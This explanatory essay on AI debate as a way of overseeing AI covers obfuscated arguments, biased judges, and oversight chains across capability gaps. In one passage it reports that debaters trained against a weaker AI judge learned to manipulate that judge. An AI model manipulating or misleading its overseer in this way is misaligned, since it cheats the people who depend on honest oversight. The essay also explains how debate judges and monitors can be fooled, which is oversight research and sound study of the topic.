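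Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. If an honest opponent doesn't know which one and only has time to examine five with the judge, there is a 5% chance that the wrong step is among them. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees five sound steps and an opponent who insists that something is wrong. The judge could reject every long argument that an opponent disputes in this way, but would then also reject correct ones. A better question from the judge wouldn't help, because neither expert knows where to look.

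Obfuscated arguments caused little trouble in the hidden-story experiment, where a few quotations could usually settle a question. They are more likely in research or large software projects, where a conclusion may rest on hundreds of steps. Judges could limit the damage by giving even odds whenever they can't follow a dispute, but they would have to recognise when that happens. Even in the human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

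### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The hidden stories gave judges almost nothing to be biased about, and in 91% of cases the judges began close to even odds. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, expecting people's beliefs about them to be weak, but still checked those beliefs. Before the debate, they asked people about the wider topic, such as whether anyone had ever built supersonic aircraft, and grouped them by their answers.

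With debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the right one. Neither increase was significant on its own, and people who started with the wrong belief still did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

AI judges could react in the opposite way. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a wrong belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancies, possibly because a debate always includes a case for what the judge already believes, while a consultant may argue only the other side. But because the model was told to hold these beliefs, it may partly have been playing a role.

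A model could also learn to exploit its judge's errors. Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, found in a 2026 experiment that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge.

### When the gap in ability grows

An opponent has to know more than the judge to be useful, so some gap in ability helps. If the gap is too wide, the judge may not be able to follow either side. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap. However, they did not vary the gap directly, and the people in their study benefited despite knowing far less than Claude.

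Engels and colleagues studied this decline in 2025 using four games, one of them a debate. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given rating gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

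One response is to divide a large gap in ability into smaller ones, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger model, which oversees an even stronger one. Each step is easier, but they all have to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59).
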